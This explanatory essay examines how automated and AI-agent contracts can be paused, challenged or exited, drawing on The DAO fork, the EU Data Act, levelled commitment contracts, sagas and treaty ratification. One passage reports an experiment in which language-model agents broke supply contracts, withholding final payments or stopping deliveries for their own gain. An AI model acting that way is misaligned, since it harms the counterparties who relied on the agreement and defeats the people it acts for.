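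On 15 July, *To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016) set out the plan for the remaining option, a hard fork. When the ledger reached block 1,920,000, expected on 20 or 21 July, the new software would move the ether in a published list of accounts to a refund program, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. An online poll, weighted by how much ether each voter held, would decide whether Geth, a widely used version of Ethereum's software, adopted the fork by default. Wilcke wrote on the blog of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development, that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, and that "no decision is the right one".

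The poll favoured the fork, which took effect on 20 July. The 27-day wait had ended by then, but the ether was still there because the attacker could only start withdrawing it once the wait was over. Some users rejected the fork and continued using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the 3.6 million ether.

### Was it right to rewrite the ledger?

The investors had a good claim to their money, since they had not really agreed to let one member withdraw the same share many times. The reversal also did little harm to anyone who had acted in good faith. The DAO's attacker had not been able to sell the ether, whereas some traders might already have resold their shares when exchanges cancelled trades in May 2010. Wilcke's plan changed only the accounts on the list. Without it, one unknown person would have held about 4% of all ether.

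Opponents answered that "code is law", meaning that investors had accepted whatever the code did and the attacker had used it as written. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because it would make every bug a term of the contract.

The practical objections are stronger. People use a public ledger partly because nobody can rewrite it, and once a majority has rewritten it for investors in a large fund, a government may ask for another rewrite. A shop that loses $5,000 to a similar bug has no hope of persuading a whole network to update its software. The poll also let The DAO's investors vote on their own refund, and that refund forced people who had avoided the fund to choose between two ledgers.

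The refund was probably fair to the investors, but a business can't count on being rescued this way. The refund would have been much harder if the attacker could have sold the ether on the first day. A week after the attack, Szilágyi wrote in *DAO Wars* (2016) that consensus on such issues took "a surprising amount of debate". Buterin advised developers to avoid putting more than about $10 million into most smart contracts until they had more experience or better tools.

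### Putting the remedy in the program

If a network is unlikely to rescue a bad deal, the parties need a way to handle it inside the smart contract. Hacking Distributed's *Posts from June 2016* (2016) includes a lawyer's post on why smart contracts need "escape hatches". Developers had some of the tools below in 2016 and have since refined and combined them.

| Tool | What it does with the battery order | Whom the buyer has to trust |
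|---|---|---|
| Time lock | Delays the payment for a fixed period after the agent orders it | Whoever can cancel the payment during the delay |
| Escrow | Holds the $80,000 until someone confirms that the batteries have arrived | The carrier or arbitrator who confirms it |
| Pause function | Lets the holder of a special key stop all payments | The key holder, who might misuse the key or lose it |
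| Several-signature approval | Releases the money only after, say, three of five managers sign | The managers, who have to be available and read what they sign |
| Challenge period | Lets the order stand unless someone disputes it in time | Someone to check the order, and whoever rules on the dispute |

If nobody can cancel a time-locked payment, the delay only gives people advance notice of it, which was roughly The DAO's situation. Escrow protects a buyer from a supplier that never ships, but not from a mistake by the buyer's own agent. If the agent orders 40,000 batteries by mistake and the supplier delivers them all, the carrier confirms the delivery and the supplier gets paid.

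A pause function can stop a fault that nobody foresaw, but it also stops unrelated payments. If the supplier's program serves 200 customers, pausing it over one disputed order holds up the other 199. A key holder could also demand money to lift the pause. Requiring several people to sign a pause makes this abuse harder, but it also delays the pause, and the DAO's attacker needed only a few hours.

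Requiring several managers to sign a transaction protects a company against one dishonest manager, but it adds little protection against wrong information if they all rely on the same source. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after its signers approved a transaction that their screens misrepresented.

These tools require some of the trust that smart contracts were supposed to make unnecessary. This is a small drawback for a company buying batteries, because it already trusts banks, carriers and its own managers.

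### A challenge period of twelve hours

The dispute period in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, with its matching bonds, is a challenge period for work that agents pass to each other. For the battery order, the two companies could similarly agree that the program will hold the buyer's money for twelve hours after each order and that the supplier will not ship until then. If the agent orders 40,000 batteries at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, the buyer has until 2 p.m. to challenge the order.

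Staff arrive at nine, which leaves them five hours. If the company's agents placed 300 orders overnight and each takes two minutes to check, one reviewer would need ten hours to check them all. Working in random order, the reviewer would get through 150 by 2 p.m., so the mistaken order has an even chance of going through unread. A reviewer who starts with the orders that differ most from the customer's usual quantities will probably reach the mistaken one within minutes.

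Suppose the reviewer finds the order at 9:05. The company puts down a $500 deposit to challenge it, and the program keeps holding the $80,000. An arbitrator named in the contract compares the order with the limit the company had signed. If the limit was 10,000 batteries, the company gets back the $80,000 and its deposit. If the limit was 50,000, the supplier gets the $80,000 and the company loses its deposit. The deposit discourages buyers from challenging every deal they regret, but it also means that no sensible buyer would challenge a mistaken order for $300.

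If nobody reviews the order, the program pays the supplier at 2 p.m. Silence therefore binds the company, as it does under option D of the European Law Institute's draft terms. An order placed at 2 a.m. on a Saturday would go through that afternoon, before anyone came back to work.

The companies could count only working hours. With an eight-hour day starting at nine, twelve working hours from that Saturday order would run until 1 p.m. on Tuesday, so the supplier would have to keep the stock available for almost three and a half days. The companies could also reverse the default, so that the program cancels any order nobody confirms. But then every order needs approval, and if someone forgets to approve one, the company doesn't get its batteries.

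Software could apply a size limit overnight and challenge any order above 5,000 batteries within a second, but the challenge would have to reach the ledger before the deadline. On a public blockchain, a supplier hoping to keep $80,000 might try to flood the network with other transactions until the deadline passed, much as an attacker could have exploited the soft fork. A longer challenge period makes this more expensive.

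### Article 36 of the EU Data Act

Since September 2025, EU law has required a way to stop certain smart contracts. Article 36 of the Data Act, as described in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*, applies to programs that carry out agreements to share data. It binds the company selling the application or, if there is no seller, a business that deploys smart contracts for others. The article would cover a program that a software company sells to a tractor maker to send sensor data to a repair firm every night, but not the battery order.

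The program has to resist errors and manipulation, control who can use it, and match the terms of the agreement it carries out. *Smart contract*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, also lists data archiving and a safe way to stop or interrupt transactions. Companies assess their own compliance and formally declare conformity, according to *What are the implications of the EU Data Act*, a summary by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

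According to Recital 104, an explanatory passage reproduced by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy, the power to stop the program implies the consent of both parties to the agreement. If the tractor maker discovers that the program is sending the repair firm far more data than they agreed, it may need the firm's consent to stop the program. The two would be wise to agree beforehand that either may stop it alone. Article 36 doesn't require a way to reverse what the program has done. A stop function might have interrupted the attack on The DAO, but it would not have returned the ether already in the child DAO.

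According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, critics in the blockchain industry objected that a power to stop a program undermines the main attraction of a ledger that nobody can change. This objection goes too far, because a developer can build a pause function into a smart contract without making the ledger editable. The article is harder to defend for programs designed to have no owner, since somebody would have to control the pause function.

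In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting the article. It argued that the stopping requirement might be incompatible with unchangeable ledgers, that terms such as "robustness" had no clear definition, and that the burden of compliance could discourage new businesses. A developer can't easily certify a "very high degree of robustness" without a standard to test against, but that is a better reason to write the standard than to drop the requirement.

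In *Draft opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs*, Brando Benifei (2026), a member of the European Parliament, also wants to deal with the legal uncertainty but keep minimum requirements, so that people can still control and audit automated data-sharing agreements.

National governments were more sympathetic to the Commission. Their draft negotiating position of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the deletion. They agreed a final position on the wider package in October, but talks cannot start until Parliament has its own. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects that to happen in February. Article 36 remains law until the EU adopts a change.

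### Two AI agents and a logo

The Data Act requires a program to match its agreement, which treats the two as separate. In 1996 Ian Grigg introduced the Ricardian contract, which ties a legal document to data that software can read. In June 2026 the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced that two AI agents had negotiated, signed and carried out such a contract, according to the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained. ClawBank sets up companies, bank accounts and digital wallets for AI agents. Shodai's software tracks an agreement's milestones and carries out the next step when one is complete.

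The agents chose to trade a logo. By the companies' account, they agreed on the scope, price, deadlines and terms of acceptance, signed the agreement electronically, and linked it to a Shodai smart contract with a single milestone. Each agent had its own legal entity, so each side of the deal was a company. Justice Conder, ClawBank's founder, denied that the deal was a scripted demonstration and said the agents' only goal was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

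Almost everything known about the deal comes from ClawBank and Shodai, which both sell the services it used. The signatures could show that the two entities agreed to the document, but an outsider would need the agents' instructions and the complete log of their negotiation to check how much help the agents had in choosing the terms. Conder's remark suggests that both agents got their goal from the same person. If so, the deal is little evidence of how an agent would cope with a counterparty whose owner wanted to take advantage of it.

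The document and the code are also unlikely to conflict in a deal for a logo with one milestone, but they easily could in a larger deal. Suppose the document requires the buyer to pay only for a logo it has accepted, but the program pays as soon as the seller uploads a file. The seller's agent uploads a blank image at 2 a.m. and receives the money. The buyer has a stronger case than The DAO's investors would have had with only the code as evidence, because a signed document shows what the program was supposed to do. But the buyer still has to recover the money from a seller that may have spent it. A one-day hold on the payment would have given someone at the buyer time to open the file.

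## Contracts with a price for backing out

Holding a payment for a day gives the buyer time to find its agent's mistake, but the supplier has to keep the goods available and usually gets nothing for waiting. In the 1990s, when researchers were designing software to negotiate for competing firms, the computer scientists Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed the "levelled commitment contract". Either side can back out at any time, without the other's consent, by paying the other a penalty set in the contract. The contract binds neither side if the penalty is zero, and is as firm as an ordinary contract if the penalty is very large.

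A contract can list the events that release each side instead of setting a price for backing out. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, explain that this suits software badly because programmers can't foresee every event, the list grows very quickly when combinations of events matter, and a party may lie about an event that only it can see. An exit penalty avoids these problems. A company that wants to cancel its agent's order for 40,000 batteries only has to notice the order in time and pay the penalty, whereas under the European Law Institute's draft terms it would have to prove that the order was unexpected.

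### When to leave, and why to wait

Suppose a buyer and a supplier agree on a price of 52.5. The buyer can back out by paying 30, and the supplier can back out by paying 20. Each then receives one outside offer, which the other cannot see. The buyer is offered the same goods at a price from 0 to 100, and the supplier is offered a price from 0 to 110 by another customer, with every price in each range equally likely.

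The obvious rule is to leave if the outside offer beats the contract by more than the penalty. Under this rule, the buyer would leave for a price below 22.5, and the supplier would leave for a customer paying more than 72.5.

But the supplier can do better by waiting. Say it has to decide first and has an offer of 80. If it leaves, it keeps 60 after paying the penalty. If it stays, there is a 22.5% chance the buyer will leave instead. The supplier would then collect the buyer's penalty of 30 and still sell for 80, making 110. Otherwise it gets the contract price of 52.5. Staying is worth about 65.4 on average, so the supplier stays.

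Sandholm and Lesser call this strategic breach. If *p* is the probability that the buyer will leave, the supplier should leave only for an offer above

price + (supplier's penalty + *p* × buyer's penalty) / (1 − *p*).

Here that is 52.5 + (20 + 0.225 × 30) / 0.775, or about 87.0.

Waiting can hurt both sides. More than three-quarters of the time, the buyer stays too, and the supplier gets 52.5 when it could have had 60 by leaving. The buyer would usually have gained too if the supplier had left. It would have paid 61.25 elsewhere on average, but the supplier's payment of 20 would have reduced its net cost to 41.25.

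The problem is worst for whichever side must decide first. The second side has no reason to wait, because it already knows what the first has done. If both announce their decisions at the same time, they are less reluctant to leave, especially if the contract cancels both penalties when both leave. Sandholm and Zhou (1999), in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts*, found that all these rules produce the same total gain if the parties choose the best price and penalties for each rule. This does not hold if the parties dislike risk.

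A company reviewing its agent's orders could face the same temptation. A manager who finds a bad order might delay cancelling it in the hope that the supplier cancels first and pays the fee. If the aim is only to correct the buyer's mistakes, the contract can let only the buyer back out, which removes the reason to wait.

### When both sides gain

With the same outside offers, the buyer and supplier could not agree on a fully binding contract. The buyer won't pay more than the 50 it expects to pay elsewhere, and the supplier won't accept less than the 55 it expects to get elsewhere. With the exit penalties above, however, the buyer's expected cost falls to about 45.8 and the supplier's expected income rises to about 61.7, even though the supplier sometimes waits when it should leave. Each side can fall back on the contract but is still free to take an unusually good offer.

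Sandholm and Lesser proved more generally that if there is some chance the buyer will find a price below what the supplier expects to get elsewhere, then for any fully binding contract, some levelled commitment contract gives both sides more on average. The same holds if the supplier might find a customer who pays more than the buyer expects to pay elsewhere.

The proof assumes that neither side minds risk, that each wants only one contract, and that their outside offers are independent and have known limits. Both must also know how likely each offer is. If the supplier misjudges the buyer's chances of a better deal, it will back out too often or too rarely, and the buyer may bear part of the loss. The proof shows only that suitable penalties exist, so two companies that choose penalties carelessly could still do worse than with a binding contract.

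### The cost of a free review window

A free review window lets the buyer cancel without penalty, which is valuable even if its agent never makes a mistake. Suppose the agent buys something for 100, and before the window closes the market price moves to 95 or 105 with equal chance. At 105, the buyer keeps the purchase. At 95, it cancels, buys the same thing elsewhere and saves 5. The right to cancel is therefore worth 2.50 on average.

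This costs the supplier money, because it gets back goods worth 95 when the market price falls and has already sold them for 100 when it rises. The supplier could charge 2.50 upfront for the window, but adding 2.50 to the contract price would not be enough. It would collect 102.50 only half the time and be left with goods worth 95 the other half, for an average of 98.75. To break even through the contract price alone, it would have to charge 105.

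Now suppose the cancellation fee is 6. If the market falls to 95, cancelling would save the company 5 but cost it 6, so it keeps the purchase. But if its agent bought the wrong thing, worth only 50 to the company whether it uses or resells it, paying 6 avoids a loss of 50, for a net saving of 44. The supplier keeps the fee and goods worth at least 95, so it loses nothing unless it has already spent money on the order.

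A fee of 6 is too low if the market price can move by 20. When the price drops to 80, the company pays 6 to save 20, a gain of 14. If that happens half the time, the right to leave is worth 7 on average. The fee has to exceed 20 to remove the incentive to leave.

| Exit fee | Average gain from leaving when prices move by 5 | Average gain from leaving when prices move by 20 | Saving on the mistaken purchase |
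|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 10 | 50 |
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 44 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 29 |

The fee therefore has to be larger than any likely price move and smaller than the loss from the mistakes the company should be able to correct. If the price could move by 60 and a mistake left the company with goods worth 50 less than it paid, no fixed fee would meet both conditions, because the company would rather keep the goods than pay a fee of 61. A shorter window helps because prices have less time to move, but staff also have less time to find the mistake.

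The fee could also depend on the market price. Sandholm and Lesser describe a US auction of radio spectrum in which bidders could withdraw their bids. If the item then sold for less, the bidder who had withdrawn paid the difference. Under a similar rule, leaving a contract priced at 100 would cost 20 if the market price fell to 80 and nothing if it rose to 120. The company could not profit by leaving when prices fell, and a buyer who had agreed by mistake would pay only what the supplier lost. But the bidders had to decide whether to withdraw before they knew the fee, and the rule works only where there is a market price.

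For the order of 40,000 batteries at $2 each, a 6% exit fee is $4,800. If the company would lose 40 cents on each of the 36,000 it doesn't need, keeping the order would cost it $14,400. Cancelling and ordering 4,000 at the same price would save $9,600 after the fee. The company would still need to decide who can cancel this way. An agent that can pay exit fees by itself might place and cancel orders all night, so the fees should count towards its spending cap.

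A court might also refuse to enforce the fee. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) warns that a party can use legal doctrines to escape an agreed penalty. English and American courts, for example, may reject a penalty for breach that is out of all proportion to the other side's interest in the contract. A fee based on the supplier's likely losses is easier to defend than one meant to deter the buyer from backing out.

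### When one withdrawal forces another

An exit fee that covers the supplier's own losses may not cover what the supplier owes to others. Suppose the company buys goods for 100 with an exit fee of 6, and a minute later the supplier orders them from a manufacturer for 90 with an exit fee of 10. If the company leaves, the supplier can leave too, but it pays 10 and receives 6. If the manufacturer's cancellation window closed at 3 a.m. and the company cancels at 9 a.m., the supplier cannot leave. The supplier can protect itself by charging the company at least 10, or by waiting until the company's window closes before ordering.

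Withdrawals can also form a loop. One firm's withdrawal can make it worthwhile for a second firm to leave another contract, and the first may then want its old deal back. Sandholm and Lesser considered banning firms from remaking a contract they had left, but a marketplace would struggle to stop them from signing a new one with the same terms. They suggest penalties that rise over time instead. For agents that don't plan ahead, the penalty must not return to its low early rate with each new contract, or the loop could continue indefinitely.

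Penalties that rise over time also suit a review window, because the longer the window stays open, the further prices can move and the more the supplier is likely to have spent on the order. The company might pay $1,600 to cancel the battery order before the supplier starts picking the stock, and $8,000 once the lorry is loaded.

### Undoing a chain of deals

Database designers worked on a similar problem in the 1980s. A program that books five flights for a customer may take a long time, especially if the customer has to approve each one. If it locks the airlines' records until it finishes, nobody else can book. But if it releases each record as it goes and then crashes, the customer may be left with only three of the five flights.

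Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a job, which they called a saga, into short steps that each take effect immediately. For each step, the programmer also writes a compensating transaction, a separate operation that undoes the step's effect. The system guarantees that it will either complete every step or compensate for the completed ones in reverse order, cancelling the third flight, then the second, then the first.

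Compensation does not put everything back as it was. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings, the program adds one, and five other people then book. Cancelling the program's seat should leave 45 bookings, whereas restoring the old figure of 40 would erase the other five. Each step takes effect immediately, so other people can act on it before the system undoes it. For example, a supplier may turn away a customer because of an order that the buyer later cancels.

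Some steps have no compensation, such as firing a missile, an example from Garcia-Molina and Salem. Others have only a partial one, such as a second letter that explains a mistake in the first. When a system can't undo its earlier steps, it may still be able to finish the job by retrying the step that failed or finding another way.

A wholesaler's agent might face this choice after making three deals in a row:

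| Deal | Planned payment | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 4,000 batteries | Pays $8,000 | Cancel for a $480 fee |
| Print boxes with a retailer's logo | Pays $500 | Impossible once the printer has finished |
| Sell the boxed batteries to the retailer | Receives $9,200 | The retailer can cancel for a $552 fee |

If all three deals go through, the wholesaler makes $700. Suppose the retailer cancels after the printer has finished the boxes. The wholesaler can't return the boxes, so it loses $500 on them, and it pays $480 to cancel the batteries. The retailer pays it $552 for backing out, which leaves the wholesaler $428 worse off than if it had made no deals.

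Going forward may be cheaper than backing out. If another retailer will pay $8,100 for the batteries, and $100 of stickers will cover the logo, the wholesaler receives $8,652 in all and spends $8,600, for a profit of $52.

The agent could also have made the deals in a safer order. If it had waited to print the boxes until the retailer could no longer cancel, the withdrawal would have brought in $552 and cost $480, for a gain of $72. The agent can't always leave the irreversible step until last, because the retailer may want delivery before the printer could finish.

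Developers are now adapting sagas to AI agents. *SagaLLM* (2025) records which steps depend on which, so that it can compensate for a failed job in the right order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for prompting a language model to work out what the compensating steps need, which the model may get wrong. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would sort actions beforehand by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and require explicit authorisation for the last group. In the wholesaler's case, the printing would need authorisation but the battery order would not.

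*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that run continuously, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. A rollback between companies also needs the other side's consent, which a contract can secure in advance by setting an exit fee.

When a compensation fails because of a bug, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest letting a programmer repair it while the saga waits. This does little harm in a database because the saga isn't locking any records, but in a chain of contracts, the other exit windows may close while the programmer is working.

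### Does an easy exit weaken the deal?

The main objection is that people make contracts so that the other side can't back out. A supplier that turns down another customer, or builds something to order, needs to know that the sale will happen. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) presents contracts between AI agents as a way for self-interested agents to cooperate at all, and a contract that is cheap to leave seems to lose that benefit.

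Sandholm and Lesser's own results partly support the objection. In one version of their model, the supplier has to turn down another customer before the buyer learns whether a better price is available. Sandholm and Lesser proved that exit penalties cannot help in this case. If the buyer leaves, it pays a third party and the supplier sells nothing, so the two are jointly worse off whatever the penalties are. In the earlier example, a supplier that lost its buyer could sell to someone else, which brought in new money.

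The reply is that some parties would take a long time to agree, or never agree, if they could not back out. Without an exit option, a purchasing agent that needs 4,000 batteries might ask three suppliers in turn and wait for each to answer. With a $480 exit fee in each contract, it can make offers to all three at once and, if they all accept, pay $960 to leave two. The exit option also lets an agent accept a deal on a rough calculation and check it properly afterwards.

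Both arguments can be right about different goods. After a cancellation, a supplier can sell standard batteries to another customer, but probably not batteries printed with the first customer's logo.

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave when the goods are useful to only one buyer. A seller could spend $8,000 to adapt a product, which raised its value to the buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer had an option to purchase it for $15,000. When the option was the only way to buy, the seller adapted the product in all 288 games, which were played between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol agents or between two Sol agents. When the buyer could drop the option at no cost and make a new offer, no seller adapted the product.

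The sellers had good reason to hold back. When Yao and colleagues asked newly started buyer agents what they would offer for an adapted product, none offered more than $1,000, and sellers accepted such offers because they had already spent the $8,000. People seem to behave differently. In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same structure, sellers invested in 67% of pairs even though the buyer could drop the option. The games with AI agents lasted one round and allowed no discussion, so a company that expects repeat business might see more cooperation.

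An exit fee alone would not have protected these sellers. If the fee is below $15,000, the buyer does better to leave and return with an offer near zero, whether or not the seller has adapted the product. If the fee is above $15,000, the buyer does better to take the product at the agreed price, again whether or not the seller has adapted it. In both cases the seller earns nothing extra by adapting the product, so it has no reason to spend $8,000 doing so.

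The fee works only if a buyer that leaves cannot come back for the same product at a lower price. Suppose leaving costs $3,000 and is final. The buyer keeps an adapted product, which is worth $7,000 more than its price, but pays the fee to avoid an unadapted one, on which it would lose $5,000. The seller then earns $7,000 if it adapts the product and $3,000 if it doesn't. Companies that want an exit fee for custom work should also rule out a cheaper second deal, though this is as hard to enforce as the ban on remaking contracts.

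Some agents already back out of contracts when it suits them, with no agreed price for doing so. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), language models carried out supply contracts lasting several weeks, with instructions to maximise their own gains. Against partners that kept to the contract, the models broke it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. One Claude Opus 5 supplier stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, having judged that losing the money was cheaper than doing the work.

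Prompts that told the models not to break contracts first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models also earned less, so a company that judges its agents by profit alone may be tempted to leave these prompts out.

Neither experiment gave the agents an agreed exit fee, so they don't show whether agents would use one sensibly. The withheld payments suggest that an agent that won't pay for goods it has received may not pay an exit fee either. The supplier would be safer if the buyer deposited the $4,800 with a third party when it placed the order.

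## Ceasefires, treaties and the time ratification takes

People may be killed while two sides consider a truce, and no payment can make up for their deaths the way an exit fee can compensate a supplier for a cancelled order. The January 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Hamas shows how slow approval can be even under great pressure. Mediators from Qatar, Egypt and the United States announced it on 15 January, Israel's cabinet approved it early on 18 January, and it took effect on 19 January. People negotiated it over months of indirect talks, so it is relevant here only for its timing.

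### From the announcement to the truce

Hamas gave the mediators written approval on the Wednesday, after receiving Israel's plans for withdrawing its army, according to a Palestinian source in Xinhua's *Hamas delivers written approval of ceasefire deal to mediators* (2025). Its ally Islamic Jihad also had to agree, and sources close to the talks told the news agency AFP that it had (Al-Monitor, 2025). Hamas had to consult internally too. The Times of Israel relayed a television report that Hamas's leaders abroad had accepted a late draft and that "everything" now depended on Muhammad Sinwar, its leader inside Gaza.

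Israel's approval took longer and was more public. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on Wednesday night that the agreement was not yet complete. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Mediators herald Gaza ceasefire and hostage deal* (2025), the unsettled details were about which Palestinian prisoners Israel would free, and the cabinet had to approve any agreement. By early Thursday, Netanyahu's office was accusing Hamas of going back on an understanding that gave Israel a veto over some of those releases. Hamas did not immediately respond.

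Israel's security cabinet approved the ceasefire deal with Hamas first, and the full cabinet approved it hours later by 24 votes to 8 (JURIST, *Israel cabinet passes ceasefire deal with Hamas*, 2025). The Supreme Court then had to give Israeli citizens a short time to object to the prisoner releases (Saudi Gazette, *Israeli government approves Gaza ceasefire deal*, 2025).

The Gaza truce was due to start at 8:30 on Sunday morning, and before then Hamas was supposed to name the first hostages it would release. It sent the names about two hours late, citing technical reasons, and the truce began at 11:15. During the delay, Israeli fire killed at least 26 people, according to Gaza's Health Ministry, which did not say whether they were civilians or fighters (Associated Press, *Gaza ceasefire takes hold and the first handover of hostages is underway*, 2025). Al Jazeera's live blog *Updates* (Rowlands,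 Rasheed and colleagues, 2025) put the number of Palestinians killed since Wednesday's announcement at 123 or more. Nearly 100 hostages were still in Gaza, and Israeli authorities believed that more than a third of them were already dead.

The cabinet vote may not have caused the wait. On Wednesday, before either cabinet met, Qatar's prime minister had named Sunday as the starting day, so a quicker vote might have changed nothing. The two sides also had to settle the prisoner list. The delay on Sunday morning is easier to explain, because everyone had approved the deal by then and the truce was held up by a list of names.

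### What an envoy can sign before the government decides

Diplomats have often had to agree to things before their governments could decide, and treaty law has several tools for this. Most are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Suppose an envoy agrees to a 30-day truce with a neighbouring state, although her government had authorised only a week.

| Tool | What it does | Use in the envoy's case |
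|---|---|---|
| Full powers (article 7) | A document names who may negotiate or sign for the state | The neighbour can ask to see it before relying on her signature |
| Signature subject to confirmation (article 12) | The signature counts in full once the state confirms it | She signs at night and her government decides in the morning |
| Ratification (article 14) | The state consents to be bound at a later, separate step | Parliament has time to vote |
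| Confirmation of an unauthorised act (article 8) | The state adopts an act by someone who had no power to represent it | If she had no authority to sign, her government can still take the 30 days |
| Interim duty (article 18) | A state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it considers ratifying | It limits what the army may do before the vote |
| Provisional application (article 25) | The states apply the treaty before it formally enters into force | The guns stop at once, pending the vote |
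| Limits on pleading lack of authority (articles 46 and 47) | A state usually can't escape by citing its own rules or a secret instruction | A one-week limit that the neighbour never heard about probably won't help |

Treaty lawyers use "ratification" for a step that both sides planned from the start. The contract lawyers who would advise the battery buyer use it for a company's decision to adopt its agent's unauthorised order, which is closer to confirmation under article 8.

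Such confirmations are rare. *Article 8. Subsequent confirmation of an act performed without authorization* (Dörr and Schmalenbach, 2012) refers to a dispute from long before the convention. In April 1941, with Denmark under German occupation, its envoy in Washington signed an agreement that let the United States build bases in Greenland. The government in Copenhagen declared the agreement void and recalled him. The United States built the bases anyway and relied on the agreement for four years, until the Danish parliament approved it in May 1945, after the occupation ended. It could do so because Denmark was in no position to remove American troops, but a weaker state would have taken a much larger risk.

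The interim duty is narrow. If a truce is due to start on Sunday, firing on Friday doesn't clearly defeat its purpose, although killing prisoners due for release on Sunday would. The duty also ends once a state makes clear that it will not ratify. A government that wants the shooting to stop while it decides whether to ratify therefore needs provisional application, which puts the truce into effect before ratification.

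A treaty applied provisionally can bind a state that never ratifies it. In 2014 an arbitral tribunal ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, under an energy treaty that Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified. A state can normally end provisional application by telling the other states that it doesn't intend to join the treaty, but it must still answer for its obligations from the period when the treaty applied. For a truce, the equivalent might be a duty to account for an attack made during the provisional period.

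Articles 46 and 47 protect states that rely on another state's consent. Under article 46, a state can plead a breach of its own law on who may conclude treaties only if the breach was obvious and the rule was fundamental. Nigeria argued that a maritime boundary its head of state had agreed with Cameroon in 1975 was invalid because its constitution required further approval. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 2002, partly because states have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutions. Article 47 covers specific instructions, such as the envoy's one-week limit. Her government can invoke the limit only if it told the neighbour before she gave the state's consent. A company that hides its purchasing agent's spending cap from a supplier faces a similar problem.

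The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines full powers as a document designating "a person or persons" to represent the state, which on an ordinary reading excludes software. But article 11 lets states consent "by any other means if so agreed". Two governments could therefore agree beforehand that a signed message from a particular system will count as consent to a truce of a particular length. Each government would then find it hard to disown a message it disliked.

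### How ceasefires usually take effect

Most ceasefires take effect without formal ratification. Leaders or commanders authorize someone to agree to the terms, either explicitly or through that person's rank, and the text sets the hour when the fighting stops. The commanders' delegates signed the Korean armistice at 10 a.m. on 27 July 1953, and it took effect twelve hours later. No parliament had to vote first, and the delay was for getting orders to the troops.

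The Gaza deal needed a political decision on the Israeli side, so Wednesday's announcement resembled a signature awaiting confirmation. The convention did not govern the deal, because it covers only treaties between states and Hamas is not a state, though it leaves open what legal force other agreements may have. In practice, a ceasefire depends less on a court's view of who had authority than on whether the fighters obey the person who agreed to it. The reported consultation with Sinwar in Gaza therefore mattered, even though Hamas leaders abroad could speak to the mediators.

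### Waiting for approval and stopping at once

People die if the fighting continues until both governments have approved a truce. If it stops before they approve it, either side can use the pause to rearm, and a government that then rejects the truce may face a stronger enemy.

Both sides had reason to fear this in January 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's report of the announcement said Hamas fighters had regrouped in some of the hardest-hit areas after Israeli forces withdrew. "They will take the time and attack again," an Israeli from Sderot, near Gaza, told the Associated Press. Hamas would be releasing hostages without any written guarantee that the truce would outlast its first 42 days. A report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) the day before the announcement described only verbal assurances from the mediators. The first phase ended in early March without agreement on the next one.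 Israel resumed large-scale strikes on 18 March, and each side blamed the other.

As a rough calculation, suppose a war kills 40 people a day and two governments need two and a half days to approve a truce. 100 people would die during the wait. An immediate pause would save them, but suppose there is also a one in four chance that one government rejects the truce, and that rearming during the pause would then cause extra deaths. The pause saves lives on average if there would be fewer than 400 of these extra deaths.

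Nobody would know these figures at two in the morning, and the governments would weigh them differently. A side that is losing few people and expects to capture a town next week may see the pause as pure loss. Its opponent, which is losing most of the 40, may badly want the pause to save lives and hold the town. A negotiator who assumes they are equally reluctant will misread both.

### A pause that lapses after 24 hours

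One compromise would be a pause that starts automatically when the negotiators agree and lapses after a day unless both governments confirm it. In an invented example, two neighbouring states at war each let an AI agent negotiate through a mediator. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, the agents agree on a pause from 6 a.m. that day to 6 a.m. on Tuesday.

Before the talks, each government tells the other that its agent may agree to one 24-hour pause a week, in which troops stop firing and hold their positions. The agent may not agree to release prisoners or give up ground, because a government that rejected the agreement the next day could not easily recover either.

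A general could object that the enemy will ask for a pause just when it is about to lose a bridge. The government could suspend its agent's authority to agree to pauses before an attack, but the enemy would then learn to expect an attack whenever the agent refused one. Suspending the authority on random days as well would keep refusals from revealing attacks, but it would also prevent some pauses that would have saved lives.

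The four hours before the pause starts at 6 a.m. give orders time to reach the front. Each government's headquarters checks the agent's signed message and passes the order down.

Some units will have lost contact, and one may still be firing at 6:10. If software treats any shot as a breach, one gun crew with a broken radio can end the truce. If officers on both sides have to judge whether the shot was deliberate, the pause depends on people who have good reason to distrust each other. The order may also take longer to carry out than the schedule assumes, because a careful officer who is unexpectedly told to stop firing will call headquarters to make sure it isn't a trick.

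**Holding positions.** For the next day the troops stay where they are and drones watch the roads.

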